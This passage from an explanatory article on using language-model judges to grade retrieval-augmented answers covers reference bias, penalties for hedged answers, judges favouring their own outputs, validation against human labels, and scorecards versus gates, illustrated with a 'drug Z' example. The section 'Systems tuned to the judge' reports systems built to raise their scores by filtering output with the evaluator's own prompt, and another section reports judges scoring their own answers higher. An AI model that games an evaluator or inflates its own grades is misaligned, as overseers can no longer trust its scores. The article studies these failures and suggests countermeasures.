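With the false references, GPT-4o did no better than a judge that rejected every answer, which would score 50%. The judges erred mostly by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. When the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer, accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the judges could do the task but relied more on what they had learned in training than on the reference.

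The reasoning models did far better. The fairest comparison is between the two Qwen versions, which are the same size and from the same family. Prompting GPT-4o, an ordinary model, to reason step by step increased its loss of accuracy on these questions from 49 points to 66, although it helped when the false references were plausible. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced the loss to 34 points. Training a model to reason may therefore make it follow the reference more closely, while only prompting it to reason may give it more room to justify its remembered answer.

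A true reference can contradict what a judge model has learned, just as a false one can, if the fact has changed. If an evaluator updates the reference dose limit for drug Z to 75 mg, a judge that learned the old limit could reject a correct answer. Lee and colleagues found that judges lost little accuracy on facts that change quickly, perhaps because models are less confident about them. A dose limit that stayed the same for years and then changed once would be more likely to cause errors.

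Newer judges can still favour true claims. Kochelka and colleagues had models write texts from true data and from data with false names, places or dates substituted, then asked judges how closely each text kept to its data. Kimi K3's scores were higher than human graders' by 0.35 points on a five-point scale when the data were true, but by only 0.16 when they were false. That is a small penalty for false data, and the task was not the same as grading against a reference. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, another 2026 model, penalised the texts from false data more than three times as much, so the choice of judge still matters.

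### Hedged answers and a judge's own answers

A judge of correctness should give the same verdict on "It was Paris" and "I'm not certain, but it was Paris". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests this by adding expressions of doubt or certainty to answers without changing their content. On GPT-4's correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 92.7% to 73.7% when the answers expressed doubt, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% to 87.0%, on a smaller sample that included incorrect answers.

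The bias was large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's answers, it won 22.8%.

All the judges in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and one of them, GPT-4-turbo, was slightly more accurate on GPT-4's correct answers when they were hedged. The results therefore don't show that a current judge has the same fault. A developer can easily check by adding "I'm not certain, but" to 100 correct answers and having the judge grade them again, which is worth doing before using the judge to choose between prompts.

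Judges can also favour their own answers. This is harder to establish, because a model that gives itself high scores may deserve them. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore compared models' scores with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers. In simplified form, their model of a judge's score is

judge's score = β × human score + γ

where β measures how closely the judge follows people, and γ is a bonus that applies only to the judge's own answers. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's when people rate both at 0.5. The researchers found such a bonus for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also favoured models from the same company. Llama 3 8B did the opposite and underrated its own answers. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by choosing a judge from a company whose models are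 not being compared.

### Several judges

*Who Judges the Judge?* describes a jury whose members change from answer to answer. For each criterion, small models estimate how likely each of ten judges is to agree with human experts on that answer. The system then averages the scores of the judges with the highest estimates, giving more weight to those with higher estimates. The resulting scores followed human rankings more closely than those of a single judge or a fixed jury.

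A jury can't correct errors that its members share. One judge in Rao and Callison-Burch's study was Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, although independent errors would have coincided only about half the time. More expensive LLM judges repeated those errors.

Agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that rewriting the unclear parts of a rubric made judges agree more with one another but not with people.

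### Systems tuned to the judge

Developers who know how the judge works can raise a system's scores by more than they improve its answers. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a RAG system called Crucible to measure how much a system could gain this way. One version of Crucible checks every candidate sentence with the automatic judge's own prompt for citation support and drops any that fail.

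In a TREC 2025 track with automatic grading, this filter raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. In another track, where people checked the citations, the precision of the team's methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. These were separate tests, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.80 doesn't measure how much the filter inflated the score. But the automatic scores for the filtered versions were all between 0.97 and 0.99, so they barely distinguished those versions any more.

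The researchers also gave Crucible the judge's prompts and the human-written nuggets for 19 older report requests. With these, Crucible scored 0.97–0.99 on every measure, including the share of nuggets covered. When the team compared one of these reports with the ordinary version, they could not agree which contained more relevant facts. One member trusted the filtered citations more, so part of the gain may be real.

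This can happen without anyone cheating, because a developer who filters answers with a popular model and a published prompt may happen to have chosen the same ones as the evaluator. The nuggets are also easier to guess if a language model wrote them. Organisers can reduce the problem by keeping nuggets and prompts secret and running the evaluation on a platform that developers can't see into. A developer can grade with a model that has no part in the system, and have people check some of the highest-scoring answers.

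Sending a judge's complaints back to the system for revision carries a different risk, because a false alarm can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues had a small Llama model revise its answers after reading complaints from Claude Haiku 4.5. The share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points when the judge had seen the source material, but fell by seven when it had seen only the question and the answer. The judge therefore needs the passages even more when its complaints are used for revision.

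### Validating a judge

A judge that works for one criterion may fail on another. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters used a scale from 0 to 2 to grade a RAG assistant's answers to students' questions about university policy. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.40 for groundedness but only 0.14 for correctness. The judge could check groundedness against the retrieved passages, but those passages can't show whether the policy they describe is still in force. Average scores would have hidden much of the disagreement, since the judge's and raters' averages for groundedness differed by only 0.04 points.

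*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of student essays, likewise recommends checking a model's scores against human scores for each task and criterion. Replacing one of the human raters with a model did not reduce the group's agreement on 91 of the 103 criteria, but anyone relying on the average would have been misled about the other 12.

A small validation for one criterion can go like this:

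1. Collect answers from the system that the judge will grade, and include enough faulty ones. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five.
2. Have two people label them independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they often disagree, the instructions need work before anyone blames the judge.
3. Use one part of the sample to improve the judge's prompt.
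4. Test the final prompt once on the rest, and count the two kinds of error separately.

Human disagreement limits what the test can show. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that automatic graders matched the human verdict significantly more often when all three annotators agreed. Annotators also disagree about citation support and nuggets, which makes those labels uncertain, so a judge can't be expected to match them perfectly.

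Kochelka and colleagues show why held-out examples matter. They improved their prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 540 examples, then tested it on 108 new ones. They report agreement as weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than large disagreements.

| Judge | 540 examples used for tuning | 108 new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 |
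| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Only DeepSeek did much worse on the new examples, presumably because the researchers had fitted the prompt to its mistakes on the old ones. They chose Kimi for the full study because Claude Opus 5 would have cost too much.

Overall agreement can also hide errors that all go in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge and people graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes:

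| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the human graders agreed on 88.3% of the answers, and kappa works out at about 0.74. But the judge passed only 85% of the answers that people considered correct (61.2 of 72.0 percentage points), while it rejected 97% of the incorrect ones (27.1 of 28.0). It therefore put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, ten points below the human figure. Many of its mistakes involved answers that were right but not very specific.

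An evaluator who knows these two rates can correct the judge's total. If the judge passes a share r of the answers, the estimated true share is

θ = (r + c − 1) / (a + c − 1)

where a is the share of correct answers that it passes and c the share of incorrect answers that it catches. If the same judge passed 70% of a new batch, the estimate would be (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1), or about 82%. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new batch. A system that gives vaguer answers than GPT-4o would lose more points, so it would need its own sample.

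A larger sample lets the evaluator estimate these rates more precisely. If a judge catches 90 of the 100 faults in a sample, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way. If it catches 18 of 20, the margin is about 13 points. The smaller sample may be enough to reject a bad judge but not to choose between two good ones.

Errors also accumulate across criteria. A judge that was right 90% of the time on each of five criteria would get all five right on only 59% of items if its errors were independent. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), judges compared pairs of responses to questions about images on several criteria. The best judge on open-ended questions, o4-mini, was right about 70% of the time on individual criteria but got every criterion right on only 33% of items. The most accurate judge also varied by criterion, with o4-mini best on completeness and GPT-5 best at spotting hallucinations.

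### The drug Z scorecard

These are the results for the original four-sentence answer:

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 2 of 4 claims (50%) | The passages don't support (a), that the drug prevents strokes, or (d), the approval date |
| Unsupported claims | 2, one potentially dangerous | (a) could lead someone to forgo a treatment that works; (d) is harmless |
| Citation support | Precision 0.50, recall 0.375 | P1 supports only part of (a); (c) cites the wrong passage; (d) has no citation |
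| Citation faithfulness | Not tested | Requires new runs with altered passages |
| Factual correctness | 2 of 4 claims (50%) | (a) is false and the limit in (b) is out of date |
| Completeness (strict vital recall) | 1 of 3 nuggets (33%) | The trial is missing, and the observational study is only partly there |
| Strength of wording | 1 of 3 sentences with evidence to compare | (a) turns an association into prevention; (b) presents an old limit as current |
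| Handling of conflicting evidence | Failed | The answer is definite although the two studies disagree |

Sentence (a) counts against the answer in almost every row, so adding up the rows would penalise the same mistake several times. The answer gets its only completeness point for including the dose, but loses a correctness point because the dose is outdated.

The reasons also help to identify repairs. Correcting (c) requires only a different citation. Correcting (b) requires a newer document in the collection.

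### Separate scores, totals and gates

A scorecard tells a developer what to repair, but it may not settle which of two systems is better. A weighted total does. The evaluator multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

total = w₁ × grounding + w₂ × correctness + w₃ × completeness

where the weights add up to 1. The weights determine how much of one fault a strength elsewhere can offset. If they are equal, an answer that includes one more of three vital nuggets can have a third more of its claims unsupported and still get the same total. Someone choosing a medical system might not accept that exchange.

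When criteria are used as gates, an answer must pass one before the evaluator considers the next, so a strong result on one can't make up for failing another. Google DeepMind's benchmark FACTS Grounding, launched in December 2024, begins with an eligibility check that fails any response that doesn't adequately address the user's request. Only the remaining responses go on to the grounding check, which requires the supplied document to support the whole response. Without the eligibility check, a system could do well by giving short, evasive answers that contain hardly any claims.

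ContextualJudgeBench, a 2025 test of how well judges compare two answers, sets out a longer sequence of criteria. The judge first considers whether the system should have refused. It then prefers the answer that keeps more closely to the passages, and compares completeness only if the two are equally grounded. If they are also equally complete, it prefers the more concise one. A small advantage in grounding therefore outweighs any difference in completeness.

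The discussion of completeness included two other answers about drug Z. The short one reports only the observational study. The long one accurately reports both studies and the limit in the 2020 leaflet, and here it ends with an extra sentence: "The drug was approved in 2011."

The table lists their scores beside the original's. The first total weights the three criteria equally. The second, a gate, gives an answer its completeness score if every claim is grounded and zero otherwise.

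| | Original | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Factual correctness | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Completeness | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Equal-weight total | 44% | 78% | 92% |
| Gated total | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The equal-weight total ranks the long answer first, while the gated total ranks the short one first and ties the long one with the original. Both rules are defensible, since the first rewards an answer for what it tells the user and the second protects users from claims they can't check.

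In this case the gate gives the worse result. It rejects the long answer over a true and harmless date, which leaves the short answer ahead even though it omits the trial. But suppose the long answer ended instead with "The drug is safe in pregnancy", which no passage mentions. Rejecting it would then be correct. With equal weights, the long answer would still score at least 83% and rank above the short one, even if the claim were false.

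An eligibility check like the one in FACTS Grounding might also reject the short answer, because that answer doesn't address the question about the dose. All three answers would then fail, and the evaluator could no longer rank them.

A gate that applies only to potentially harmful unsupported claims would handle these cases better. It would fail the original because of (a), pass the long answer with the approval date, and fail the version with the claim about pregnancy. But it requires judging harm, and a judge of harm needs validating like any other judge.

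The best way to report the results depends on the decision they will inform. Developers looking for faults need the separate scores and the list of failed claims. A hospital deciding whether to release a system can set a limit on dangerous errors, then compare the completeness of the systems that pass. Someone who has to rank many systems may need a weighted total, but should fix the weights before seeing the results, because it is easy to choose weights afterwards that favour a preferred system.

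Published results should include the judge model, its prompts, its error rates on the human-labelled sample, and who or what wrote the nuggets, because the choice of nugget writer strongly affects the completeness score.
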